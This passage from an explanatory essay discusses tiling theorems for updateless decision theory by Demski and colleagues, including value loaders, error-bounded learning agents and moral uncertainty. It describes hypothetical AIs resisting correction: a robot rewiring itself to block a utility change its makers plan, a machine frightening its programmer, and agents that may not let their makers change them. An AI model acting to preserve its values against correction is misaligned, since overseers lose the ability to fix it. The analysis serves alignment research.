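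Fine-Grained Fairness also excludes a possibility that a commenter on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* raised. A person choosing how to program an AI may decide much as other people do, while the AI, a thousand years later, decides much as other superintelligences do. The person's choice and the AI's choice could then be evidence about different things, even if they led to the same action. The person might therefore want the AI to follow some rule other than UDT. Demski replied that a proof of tiling would need to assume that this doesn't happen, and the commenter doubted that assumption would hold in practice.

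Faith in Joint Argmax is also demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A player may trust herself to find a good move but can rarely say exactly how good it will be.

### Designs that learn

All four theorems assume that the agent's values stay fixed. Suppose the robot's makers will replace its utility function tonight, so that tomorrow it will want deaths instead of cakes. It then can't be certain that tomorrow's action will be the best by its current values, so Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails. A cake is worth 1 to it now and a death 0, so if it would otherwise cause three deaths tomorrow, it strictly prefers to rewire itself to bake. The theorems also hold the prior fixed, so they don't cover an agent whose prior gradually takes in evidence.

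The updateless value loader can satisfy the assumptions, because its utility function stays the same when its makers say "cake". But it would then preserve a bad value map just as it would a good one. A machine that frightens its programmer into saying "death" would have no more reason to edit its map than a machine that asks politely. The theorems also cover only the changes an agent makes to itself, so they don't establish that it would let its makers change it. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the approach to trust between people and AI systems, but say it is far from offering much practical advice.

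*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up on a personal website, tries to weaken the chess player's assumption. If the agent expects its later choice to fall short by at most *ε*, it expects to gain at most *ε* by modifying itself. Errors from the other assumptions add to this one. Under some further conditions, the average error tends to zero over time for a type of learning agent that tests its estimates against the rewards it receives.

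An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. An agent that wrongly wanted to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would do so 1,000 times in the first million rounds, or 0.1 per cent of the time, and the proportion would keep falling. If one of those modifications were permanent, the low average would do little to limit the harm. Demski and colleagues had already noted that an agent can't learn how good such changes are by trial and error, because at no point has it seen all their consequences. The follow-up also assumes that the true value of each pair of actions stays fixed while the agent learns it, so it covers an agent discovering what its actions are worth, but not one whose values change.

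In his essay *coherent care*, Demski acknowledges that UDT's need for a prior is a real drawback. By contrast, an evidential agent needs only its current beliefs, and a causal agent needs those and knowledge of what causes what. He thinks the drawback is especially serious when an agent's concepts change, which matters for trust between humans and AIs. As one remedy, he mentions that the agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both.

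The essay also sketches a way for an agent's values to differ from one decision to another without creating conflict between its earlier and later selves. The agent would face the same moral uncertainty in every decision, such as whether dogs or apples matter, and only its beliefs about the answer would change. An agent with no such uncertainty would follow ordinary UDT. An uncertain agent would need a policy that no alternative could beat by some of the possible values without doing worse by others. If the possibilities are divided finely enough, this leads back to an agent that updates on everything. The dog machine could then keep its design on Tuesday and still refuse to give up dogs for apples. Demski presents this as an idea to develop, and the essay doesn't prove that such an agent would keep its design.
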